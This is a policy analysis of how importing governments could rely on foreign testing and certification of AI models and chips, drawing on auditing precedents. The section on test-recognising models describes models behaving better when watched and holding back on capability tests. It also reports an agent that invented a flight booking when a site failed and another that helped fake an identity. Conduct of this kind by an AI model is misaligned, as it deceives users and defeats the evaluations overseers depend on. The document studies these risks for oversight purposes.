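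Schwab and colleagues left out defence and national security, where much of the testing for hidden flaws would take place, so some governments may do more than the study shows. They also counted strong and weak provisions equally. Even so, a civilian regulator in most of these places could publish a worrying result but not keep the model out.

Separate tests can also start from different definitions. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶, and a model must meet two further conditions. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face the EU's strictest duties but fall below South Korea's threshold.

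If each of the twenty jurisdictions funded an office at CAISI's current budget of $15 million a year, together they would spend $300 million a year. If each instead spent the $100 million that Sexton thought necessary to vet every frontier model, the total would be $2 billion, mostly for running the same tests on the same few models.

Refusing untested models would also harm a country. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that middle powers cannot build frontier AI because they lack the capital, energy, chips and talent, and that firms and governments with weaker AI will fall behind. He also considers weaker AI a security risk, since attackers will have better systems. He wrote the essay to accompany a report on how Washington could promote AI exports to its allies, so he has a stake in the conclusion. But his point about attackers weakens the idea that refusal is always the safe choice.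 Home testing also cannot stop an exporting country from cutting off access to a model that has passed every test, another danger he describes.

### Dubai's approved certifiers

The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a business district with its own laws, is trying another arrangement, in which it relies on certificates that show compliance with its own rule. That rule, Regulation 10, covers systems that process personal data with some autonomy and adds restrictions for high-risk ones, according to Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026). Waystone's *A Guide to AI Regulation in the DIFC* explains that a high-risk system needs a certificate under a scheme set up by the district's data protection commissioner, and that the DIFC approves the bodies that issue it.

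Schwab and colleagues call this the most explicit third-party certification system in their sample. The commissioner set it up using existing powers to accredit data protection certifiers, without founding a testing institute, which makes it an attractive model for a small government. But the certificate covers how an AI system handles personal data and whether people keep control of the system, so it would not reassure anyone about a planted flaw.

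The scheme is also unfinished. In June 2026 the DIFC consulted on clearer certification duties and on new powers for the commissioner to recognise accreditation and certification schemes, according to Gulf News' *Proposed changes focus on AI systems, certification and data governance* (2026). Depending on their final wording, these powers might let the commissioner accept a foreign scheme that meets the district's needs.

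### Pooled testing among allies

Critics of strict self-reliance reply that countries can share the work of testing and still decide for themselves what the results mean. The joint test of Kimi K3, which gave Britain and the United States one set of findings, is a small example.

A pool's results are most convincing when it tests a product from outside the group. If Canada and Japan joined the United States in a pool that tested an American model, they would be relying partly on the government of the developer's home country. Each member could write some of the questions and see all the answers, so that no member could steer the result by leaving a subject out.

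Sharing questions makes them harder to keep secret. If each of ten members independently had a 2% chance a year of leaking the test, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Each member could keep a few questions of its own private, but members would then have to do some of the work separately.

### Certifiers abroad who answer to the importer

A government can also choose a certifier in the exporting country. Since the 1980s many developing countries have hired companies such as SGS to inspect goods before shipment, mainly to check price, quantity and quality. Kenya could likewise hire a laboratory in California to test an American model against a Kenyan rule. Kenya would write the questions, pay the fee and receive the full report, and it could dismiss the laboratory for bad work. Under a mutual recognition agreement, the United States would choose the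 laboratory instead.

This addresses the certifier's incentives better than its legal obligations. The laboratory would still have to obey American courts and export controls, which might stop it from sending Kenya the most important evidence. It would also need the developer to give it access, and a developer has less reason to do that for Kenya than for the European Union. Several countries could hire the same laboratory to improve their bargaining position.

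The arrangement would not have helped much with the H20, because a laboratory in California working for the CAC would have needed Nvidia's designs, and the US government could have forbidden the laboratory to describe them to the CAC.

### Joint inspection by rivals

Just Security suggests a neutral, technical international agency for rivals, with China helping to write the standards and all governments deferring to its assessments. Deferring is a lot to ask on a security question. More modestly, both sides could test the same item and each draw its own conclusions.

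The United States and the Soviet Union did something like this in 1988. Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan, each with their own equipment. The experiment helped the two governments agree on how to verify a treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests.

American and Chinese laboratories could run the same published weights on their own computers and compare the results without revealing their test questions beforehand. Chips would be harder to test. Engineers from both countries could pick H20s at random from one shipment and examine them side by side, and they would probably agree on how the chips behaved. But nuclear scientists had an explosion to measure, while the Chinese engineers would be looking for a kill switch that nobody had used and that Nvidia says does not exist.

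## Whether tests can support a certificate about a model

Two competent laboratories that measure the memory bandwidth of the same H200 will get nearly the same figure. A foreign official needs similar agreement about an AI model, because a verdict is worth relying on only if another competent examiner would have reached it too. How closely examiners would agree depends on what the certificate claims. It might make a claim about a score (the model scored X on test Y), an inability (the model lacks a dangerous ability Z) or conduct (the model will behave safely in use).

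### One model, three possible certificates

Kenya's central bank, for example, might let banks use a foreign AI agent only if a laboratory in Singapore certifies that the agent poses little hacking risk. The laboratory might test the model on 100 hacking exercises, ten times each, and the model might fail all 1,000 attempts.

To certify the score, the laboratory needs only its logs, the exact model version and the settings it used. A second laboratory could check the score by running the same exercises.

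Showing that a model can't do something takes far more evidence than showing that it can. If a model fails all of 1,000 test attempts, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that it succeeds less than about 0.3% of the time. But a criminal can keep trying, and at 0.3% per attempt, 1,000 attempts would give him a 95% chance of at least one success. To show that his chance is below 1%, the laboratory would have to show that the model succeeds in fewer than 1 in 100,000 attempts, which takes about 300,000 test attempts without a success. It would also need grounds for thinking that its exercises resemble a real bank's network, and that the criminal has no better prompts or tools than the testers had.

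Safe conduct means that the agent, working inside a bank, will not break into systems it isn't authorized to use. If Kenyan banks gave it a million tasks a day and the central bank would tolerate one break-in a year, the break-in rate would have to be below 1 in 365 million tasks. Showing this by testing alone would take about 1.1 billion tasks without a break-in, and the result would be valid only if the model behaved in the test as it does at work.

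Nobody will run a billion realistic tasks for one certificate, so claims about a model's behavior depend on other evidence, such as how the developer trained it. Examiners can reasonably disagree about how strong that evidence is.

### When laboratories run the same test

Testers may have to work together to reproduce even a single score. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first joint test by a network of government testing offices. The American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same school maths problems, and their results differed by more than five percentage points. After comparing code and transcripts, the teams found that their programs extracted the model's answers differently and set different limits on the length of its working. When they aligned the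 settings, Singapore's figure rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. Scores this close are good enough to certify, but commercial certifiers competing for clients may be less willing to share their code.

Agents, which use tools to carry out a task in several steps, are harder to test. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by the Singaporean and Korean institutes. Each built its own test system and ran the same 12 routine tasks on the same three models, ten times per task. Both used the same marking criteria and the same AI model as marker. One task was to send a meeting summary to another company without revealing that the agent's own side was considering suing that company.

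On the six tasks that Singapore designed, one model did everything correctly and safely in 58.3% of Singapore's runs but only 35.0% of Korea's. With 60 runs in each country, chance would rarely produce so wide a gap, so differences between the two test systems probably account for most of it. In the other five comparisons, the two countries' results were within five points of each other. If a law had required 50%, the model would have passed in Singapore and failed in Korea.

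Nearly all of that gap concerned whether the model did the job properly. Singapore found that the model handled data safely in every run, and Korea in 98.3% of runs. For all three models, the institutes' figures for fully safe runs were within eight percentage points of each other, so a certificate limited to data handling would have matched the other institute's results better than one covering the whole job. But an agent can also look safe because it fails early, since it cannot leak data in an email it never sends. The institutes excluded safety checks that did not apply for this reason. For one model on the same six tasks, this removed 2.1% of the checks in Singapore and 12.8% in Korea.

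Test results also vary by language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two chat models' safeguards in ten languages. Results in the other nine were within about 10–15% of those in English. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's next exercise, which tested agents on tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The better of two models behaved safely in about 33% of tasks in its worst language and 57% in its best. Only part of that spread is due to the models, because the testers ran each language only once and translation errors sometimes broke the agents' tools. Still, Kenya's government should not assume that a result obtained in English holds in Kiswahili.

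Laboratories increasingly use one AI model to mark another, because people cannot read every transcript. In the chat exercise, disagreement between the AI marker and human markers was highest in Japanese, at 18.9% of answers. With agents, the two AI markers disagreed with people in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the marker and the language. The AI markers were usually more lenient than people. A common mistake in the chat exercise was accepting an answer that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful help.

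The law that applies can also change a result. Canadian evaluators marked the Cantonese answers and found that a question meant to tempt the models into infringing copyright did not work, because it concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. A certificate that a model respects copyright has to name the country whose law the testers applied.

Results also vary within a single laboratory. In the hacking part of the same exercise as the agent tests, British, Australian and EU testers gave two models ten attempts at each of 79 puzzles. One model solved 57% of the puzzles on some attempts but not others, and the other did so for 49%. A laboratory that allowed only one attempt per puzzle would have wrongly recorded many puzzles as beyond a model's ability. That would not matter much for an average score, but it would be a serious error in a claim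 that a model cannot do something, because a criminal needs to succeed only once.

### METR's verdict on Anthropic's case

No certifier has issued an inability or conduct certificate for a frontier model. The nearest equivalent is a developer's own argument with an outside review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents its argument about misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims that its developer did not intend, as eight numbered claims. One concerns inability, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Others concern conduct, including that a model is very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects everything the model does.

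In October, three METR researchers reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the methods behind its conclusion would have revealed a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight. It relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it, though the company removed nothing.

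The reviewers accepted Anthropic's claim about its models' behavior mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or the training. This reason weakens as models become more capable, so the same reviewers could look at the same safeguards a year later and no longer agree.

Evaluators can dispute whether a model lacks a capability. METR thought that the same models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. In an earlier review, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. A Kenyan official could get an informed guess about these models from METR, but not proof, if the law required it.

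### Models that recognise a test

During 2026, developers and evaluators reported that newer models more often show signs of knowing they are being tested. This most weakens claims about conduct, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. It also weakens claims that a model cannot do something, if the model holds back. Adding more tasks to a test helps only a little. If a model recognised 99% of the tasks as tests and behaved perfectly in those, only one task in 100 would show how it normally behaves, and the laboratory would not know which one.

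Anthropic says one limitation of its argument is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Testers can most easily count the cases in which a model mentions the test, but a model might recognise a test without writing that down.

In the joint exercises, models rarely mentioned being tested, and when they did they sometimes behaved worse. Seah and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to invent an identity and use it to apply for an American social security number. The agent complied, called the task an exercise and advised using such simulations responsibly. In the Singaporean and Korean test, an agent that could not open an external booking site decided it was in a test environment, made up a booking and started adding the flights to the user's calendar. A laboratory therefore cannot correct for test awareness by lowering every model's score slightly.

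More realistic tests would make it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested, but they carry their own risks. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic temporarily stopped running many tests that give models internet access after incidents in its own testing. An agent in a Kenyan bank would probably have internet access, so a realistic test would need to include it.

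### How long a verdict lasts

A certificate describes the performance that testers got from a model, and later users may get more. In the 2024 pilot, the British institute gave Llama 3.1 plain instructions for a reading test, and it scored 73.3 out of 100. The American institute asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent longer refining its prompts and got 82.7 from the same model. If someone had used the British result to certify that the model could not reach 80, the certificate would have been proved wrong within weeks.

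Extra testing effort does not always improve a model's results, and a certifier cannot know in advance whether it will for a given model. In the network's hacking exercise, neither changing the prompts nor removing one of the agent's tools had a significant effect, and doubling the amount of text a model could work through brought almost no improvement. The choice of puzzles affected the results much more.

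The length of a certificate can depend on how far the model scored below the limit. If Kenya excluded any model that solved more than 30% of a set of hacking exercises, a model that solved 12% would still pass after a new prompting method added ten percentage points, but one that solved 27% would not. The first model's certificate could reasonably last a year, and the second's a few months at most, or until someone published a better prompting method.

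A verdict can become outdated sooner if the model changes. Under EU law, the certifier decides which changes need a new assessment, but it can only do this if it learns of them. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many companies build on models that another firm maintains and may update without notice. A Kenyan bank could make no changes to an agent after the laboratory certified it and still end up running it on a different model.

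Slow certifiers also fall further behind than they used to. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. At that pace, if a testing laboratory takes six months to examine a model, the newest models improve as much in that time as they once did in a year.

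### Safety cases and common methods

When testing cannot settle a question, engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power write a safety case, which is a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its three layers are a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. For the Kenyan bank, the claim might be that the agent will not damage the bank's systems. The evidence might include the hacking tests and a record showing that the agent holds no administrator passwords.

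Lee and colleagues explain why the method does not transfer easily to AI. An aircraft maker designs to a specification, while an AI developer discovers what a model can do after training it. There is often no agreed right answer to test against, so the argument becomes that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces. They propose standard templates, a tool for government bodies or accredited third parties to check each case, and a registry of verified cases for agencies to share. If foreign regulators could also read the registry, Kenya could accept the evidence in a case but reject one step of the argument.

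Anthropic's numbered claims have much the same structure. Four supporting claims lead to its conclusion that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. They concern earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, the training of the current models and tests of the current models. In each of the four, Anthropic calls the outcome only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them.

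The value of combining several lines of evidence depends on whether they could all fail for the same reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader initially sees a 20% chance of misalignment, and that each line of evidence is three times as likely to look reassuring for an aligned model as for a misaligned one. Four independent, reassuring lines would cut the chance to about 0.3%. But experience with earlier models is reassuring only if the tests would have detected problems in those models. If all four lines depended on the same tests, they would count as one, and the chance would still be about 8%.

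Testers have begun to agree on good practice. The three institutes in the pilot suggested registering a test's details before running it and agreeing on how to report negative results. According to Ryan, Anthropic recommends checking AI markers against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty and recording the settings so that others can repeat the test. In *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site but not as the organisation's view, Tiedrich (2026) sees a consensus forming across countries that evaluation has to improve, even though they regulate AI differently. Tiedrich adds that countries with mature tests might still differ on whether to make them compulsory. As with face recognition, governments could use the same test method under different laws.

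### What a laboratory can certify now

Defenders of certificates can accept nearly all of this and still argue that a narrow certificate is useful. Car buyers use crash ratings, although the ratings come from a few collisions at fixed speeds and can't predict the outcome of a particular accident. A certificate that names the test, the model version and an expiry date lets an official compare two models, reject the worse one and notice when a new version performs worse.

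The test still has to measure the right thing. Ryan gives Anthropic's example of a test that counts how often a model refuses to discuss suicide. A model that refused every such question would score well but leave a person in crisis without help. Developers who know a test's questions may also train a model for it.

The evidence supports roughly this division:

| Requirement | Can a laboratory certify it now? |
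|---|---|
| The model is the version that the certifier examined | Yes, if officials can check a hash of its weights |
| It reaches a pass mark on a named test with fixed settings | Yes, if it passes by more than laboratories typically differ |
| The developer ran the tests it promised | Yes, if the certifier can see the records |
| It can do a named dangerous thing | Yes, since one verified success is enough |
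| It leaks data in no more than a set share of listed tasks | Partly, because laboratories still differ by several points |
| It cannot do a named dangerous thing | Only if it fails by a wide margin, and only for a limited time |
| It will behave safely in use | No |
| It contains no planted flaw | No |

Kenya could write its rule around the upper rows. It might ask two laboratories to run the same exercises, ten attempts each, and publish their settings, then accept the worse result for six months or until the model changes. It could cover the agent's conduct by putting the requirement on the bank instead of the model. An inspector can check which systems the agent can reach, whether a person approves each payment, and whether the bank can switch the agent off. A second inspector would very likely find the same.

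## Whether paid certifiers report what they find

Even if any two inspectors would judge a requirement alike, a foreign official cannot rely on the certificate if the inspector misreports what she found. In most certification, the seller chooses and pays the certifier, so a certifier that often fails products may run out of clients.

Suppose Colombia's health ministry will buy an American model for reading X-rays only if a laboratory in California certifies that it meets a Colombian accuracy rule. The developer hires the laboratory, and the model narrowly fails. The laboratory can report the failure and probably lose the client, or it can rerun the test with more favorable settings and certify the model.

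Let G be the profit that the laboratory expects from keeping the client, p the chance that somebody exposes a false certificate, and L what the laboratory would then lose. Honesty pays when

p × L > G

Suppose a client is worth $1 million to a laboratory, and the laboratory would lose $10 million if caught issuing a false certificate. The chance of being caught then has to be above 10% to make lying unprofitable. Both the chance and the loss are smaller when the relying authority is foreign. Colombian officials cannot walk into the laboratory or demand its records. If they did uncover a false certificate, they could not take away the laboratory's licence and would have to sue in California. If the chance of being caught is 15% when the relying authority is American, a false certificate has an expected cost of $1.5 million, which is more than the client is worth. If distance halves both the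 chance and the loss, the expected cost falls to $375,000, which is less than the client is worth.

Many paid certifiers would tell the truth, but a ministry in Bogotá cannot easily tell which ones. An audit can also be worthless even if nobody lies. Carlson and Huneke's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* cites a US Senate report in which a chip company's audit official conceded that its audits of distributors were "scripted". It adds that the US government does not consider third-party audits sufficient evidence about forced labour in Xinjiang, and that China has made it harder for its nationals to help enforce other countries' rules.

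### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that provides the best evidence on what changes a certifier's behaviour. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had hired private firms to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Under rules that looked strict, audit firms could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their licence for a false report.

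Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but doing the work properly cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. At the average price, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system, and the researchers and the regulator made four changes for the rest.

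1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

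Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, and that 73% had readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. Back-checks at the same plants found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

The new system made a false reading of this kind about 80% less likely, but some auditors continued the practice. They still placed 39% of plants in the band just below the particle limit, while the back-checks placed 14% there.

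The plants responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for them. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. Honest reports seem to have reduced pollution most where plants expected someone to act on them.

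Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The false reports therefore came largely from how the market worked, not from a few bad firms that stricter accreditation could have screened out.

Duflo and colleagues could not measure the effect of each change separately because they introduced most of them together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which is some evidence that it worked, but this is a comparison over time and not part of the random design. They argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor can accept a higher fee without reporting more accurately if nobody checks the work, and back-checks do little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor.

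The researchers tentatively estimated the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They warned that the back-checkers might start colluding with the auditors over a longer period. The experiment also took place within one state, where a checker could reach the plant within days and the regulator could shut it down. A foreign authority would have to recreate both conditions.

Even Gujarat kept only part of the package. It adopted random assignment and fixed fees in 2015 but had still not introduced on-site back-checks in 2019, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie, which funded the study, suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain the delay. National rules issued by India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment, but they leave fees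 to later guidelines, and two clauses still refer to auditors assigned by the project's owner.

Client-paid auditing has also gone wrong in the carbon market, where buyers often live far from the projects they pay for. Cynthia Giles and Cary Coglianese studied 95 offset projects that had passed an audit despite claiming too many credits. They blamed "economic incentives and an unconscious bias" in the client's favour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025). Verra, which registers the projects, replied that the researchers had picked ones they already knew were faulty from the 2,485 on its register. The study therefore cannot show how often auditors fail, but it does show that they wrongly passed at least 95 projects, or about 3.8% of the register.

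### Breast implants with a European certificate

Between 2001 and 2010, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold about half a million breast implants filled with cheap silicone that was not approved for medical use. It exported 84% of its output, to 64 countries, according to W Radio's *Justicia de Francia ordena indemnizar a 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos* (2026). PIP's notified body, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland (separate from TÜV SÜD), issued the certificate that allowed it to use the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity. The mark helped the implants become popular in Colombia and Venezuela.

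PIP hid its home-made gel during the certifier's annual checks, but the Cour d'appel (2021) in Aix-en-Provence found that comparing the company's purchases of approved gel with the number of implants it made would have revealed an obvious mismatch over several years. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, noted in *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023) that PIP had bought none of the approved gel in 2004 and that the auditors had access to the accounts showing this. The auditors had also played down the faults they found, recommended keeping the certificate, and grown steadily closer to the company.

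Patients then had to establish whether a certifier owed them anything. A court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the judgment, and the Cour de cassation overturned that reversal in 2018 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). Meanwhile, a German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, took her case to the EU's Court of Justice. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, explain that the court considered notified bodies to be there to protect patients but left liability to each country's courts. Wery (2017), in *Dispositif médical non conforme*, adds that a notified body has no general duty to monitor the manufacturer but must act on signs that a device may not comply.

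National courts then had to work out what that meant. Germany's federal court, the Bundesgerichtshof, ruled in *VII ZR 151/18* (2020) that patients could not rely on PIP's contract with the certifier, though they might still have a claim in tort. In France, the Cour de cassation held in 2023 that patients and distributors outside the EU could also claim compensation, because the CE mark inspires trust there too. The French ruling is the most useful precedent so far for a foreign buyer of certified AI, since high-risk systems under the AI Act also carry the CE mark.

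In January 2026, almost 16 years after the fraud came to light, the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay 371 women final compensation of €6,000 to €47,000 each, according to Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*. They were 341 British women, 17 Bulgarians, 12 Irish women and one Colombian. Other women had received only provisional payments, and their lawyer expected more rulings over the next two years.

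PIP's insurance was little help to patients abroad because it covered harm only on French territory, as Neumann explains in *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz*. In *Urteil in der Rechtssache C-581/18* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that patients could not use the EU's general ban on nationality discrimination to challenge that limit.

The EU has since changed its medical device law, which now requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. The AI Act requires periodic audits of a seller's quality management but does not require any of them to be unannounced.

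### The Boeing 737 MAX

Much of the certification of the 737 MAX took place inside Boeing, so nobody needed to bribe or flatter an outside certifier. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised some Boeing employees to approve design work on its behalf. Under ISO/IEC 17000, these employees were first-party assessors, but their approvals contributed to a government certificate that other countries accepted with limited checks of their own.

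One of the 737 MAX features to approve was MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Nine foreign aviation authorities joined American officials in reviewing how it was approved, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Nine CAAs to Join FAA in 737 MAX Review* (2019). The panel found too few FAA specialists on the project and evidence that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on employees who held FAA powers, Insurance Journal (2019) reported. AVweb's *Review Panel* quotes the panel's finding that delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved, but that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

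Foreign authorities acted before the FAA did, and before the panel met. After the second crash, on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft within a day. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU followed on 12 March, while the FAA was still saying it saw no basis for a grounding. The FAA grounded the aircraft the next day.

The FAA cleared the redesigned aircraft to fly in November 2020, but Canada and the EU studied the flight controls themselves and flew their own tests before approving it in January 2021. Both added conditions, such as letting pilots switch off a false stall warning that had distracted the crews. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

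The authorities could do this because they employed aircraft engineers and could close their skies to a manufacturer that needed their markets. They also had a specific suspicion to investigate and did not repeat the whole certification. Colombia has no comparable staff for frontier models and would find it harder to keep out a model that people can use over the internet.

### Why ship certificates work better

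Shipowners also choose and pay their certifiers, yet governments around the world rely on the results. Classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register in Britain and DNV in Norway, inspect a ship's hull and machinery, and many governments let them issue the safety certificates that treaties require.

Port inspections hold the societies accountable. When a ship enters a foreign port, the local authorities may board it, compare its condition with its papers and hold it until the owner repairs serious defects. European countries and Canada coordinate these inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding and detain several hundred ships a year. If inspectors think the society that certified the ship should have caught a defect, they count the detention against that society, and the group publishes every society's record.

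A classification society's poor record raises the risk score of the ships it certifies. High-risk ships are inspected every five or six months, compared with every two or three years for the safest ships, so owners have a commercial reason to avoid a lax society. The leading societies have also agreed to pass on a ship's records and details of any unfinished repairs when it changes society, which makes it harder for an owner to escape a strict one.

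The world lost more than 200 large ships a year in the early 1990s and now loses a few dozen. Better ships and navigation explain part of the decline, and the system of ship certification and port inspection has had bad failures. But it shows that certification can work even when the seller pays the certifier, if the relying authority regularly examines the goods itself and keeps track of who certified them. Governments can also inspect chips at ports, and anyone can rerun tests on a model with published weights. Colombian inspectors can't examine a closed model this way, because the model itself never reaches them.

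### Rules for certifying AI

A public authority should choose the certifier, by lottery where there are enough qualified firms. A lottery would be easy for chips because many laboratories could measure an H200. Few auditors are qualified to assess frontier developers, and each needs months to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in such cases. A regulator might assign an auditor for three years and then replace it.

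The seller can still bear the cost if it pays into a fund that gives the certifier a fixed fee. The fee has to cover the work. Brundage and colleagues put even a limited audit of a frontier developer at $300,000 or more, so a foreign official should distrust a $50,000 audit. Paying certifiers for accuracy works better for chips, where a second measurement settles who was right, than for model audits, where honest examiners may disagree.

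The right rate of back-checks depends on how many certificates each firm issues. If an authority back-checks a share b of certificates at random, the chance that it examines at least one of k false ones is

1 − (1 − b)^k

At Gujarat's back-check rate of 20%, a firm that signed 20 false certificates would have a 99% chance of a back-check on at least one, but an auditor who signed one false report on a frontier model would have only a 20% chance. If the back-check exposed the lie only half the time, the chance of being caught, p, would be 10%, which is the break-even point for the laboratory in California. Authorities should therefore back-check at least half of the reports on frontier models. They should begin with the logs and the hash of the weights, since a second test score may differ even if the first report was honest.

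Before accepting a foreign certifier, an importing country should require it to agree that it can be sued in that country's courts and to carry insurance valid there. When the oil tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in 1999, French courts held the Italian classification society that had certified it liable. But after the *Prestige* polluted the Spanish coast in 2002, Spain sued that tanker's American certifier in New York and lost, because it could not show that the certifier had been reckless.

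Finally, the relying authority should be able to stop accepting a certifier without anyone else's consent, and should publish its reasons. Gujarat could already withdraw auditors' licences, but that threat alone had not kept them honest. Authorities may hesitate to ruin a firm over one bad report, so they also need a milder step, such as doubling the back-checks on the firm's work, as ports do with ships.

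The proposals described so far meet these rules to very different degrees.

- ARI's plan comes closest, because the government would eventually assign a second verifier, fees would pass through a public fund, and a good report would not protect the developer from lawsuits.
- Brundage and colleagues would have an overseer repeat some audits and withdraw credentials, and would end payment by the developer at the high level, but they take no firm position on liability shields.
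- The EU's AI Act lets most sellers choose and pay their notified body, though it requires the body to have liability insurance and lets the authorities withdraw its designation.
- A mutual recognition agreement would leave choice and payment with the seller, and neither government could remove the other's certifier alone.
- The US chip-testing rule lets the bureau drop a laboratory at any time, but the exporter chooses the laboratory and the rule sets no rate of back-checks.
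- Grunewald's export auditors would need accreditation and could face penalties, but importers would hire them.
- The security consultants in the Gulf fall short on independence, because they help to design the controls they monitor.
- METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but Anthropic chose it and can end its access.
- Ball's plan fails on choice and liability, since developers would pick among competing certifiers and gain protection from some lawsuits.
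- Anthropic's draft bill would require no licence for evaluators, so there would be none to withdraw.
- If Colombia hired the laboratory in California itself, it would control choice, payment and dismissal, but it would have to pay for the back-checks and write liability into the contract.

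## Whether governments accept each other's verdicts on security

A foreign government can refuse to act on a certificate even when the laboratory that issued it is competent and honest. Governments have often promised to accept each other's checks, and they have kept those promises much better for some goods than for others. They have hardly any record on AI yet, so the evidence has to come from promises covering radios, medicines and security-tested software.

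### The EU-US agreement of 1998

The European Community and the United States concluded negotiations on their *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) in June 1997 and signed it the following May. It contains a general framework and six product annexes, which had very different outcomes.

| Annex | What the examiner judged | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunication equipment | Whether devices met technical limits | Worked |
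| Electromagnetic compatibility | Whether stray emissions disturbed other devices | Worked |
| Recreational craft | Whether small boats met safety rules | A weak test, since American makers certify their own boats at home |
| Electrical safety | Whether equipment could shock or burn people | Never worked, and the EU later suspended it |
| Medical devices | Makers' quality systems and some products | Never got past the trial stage |
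| Medicines | Controls inside factories | Stalled, then took full effect in July 2019 |

According to the US Trade Representative's *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions*, even the two successful annexes needed changes to their transitional terms before the joint committee listed any certifiers. US and EU regulators then accepted radio tests from the other side's laboratories.

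The electrical annex failed because the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which decides which laboratories may certify equipment for American workplaces, would not accept a European government's assessment of a laboratory's competence. It insisted on judging each European laboratory itself, as it did American ones.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was responsible for the annexes on medicines and medical devices (Federal Register, 1998). Under the medicines annex, government inspectors, not private certifiers, would check factories in their own territory, and the other side would rely on their reports. The agreement gave the two sides three years to assess each other's inspectorates, but they did not finish, and the annex went unused for more than a decade.

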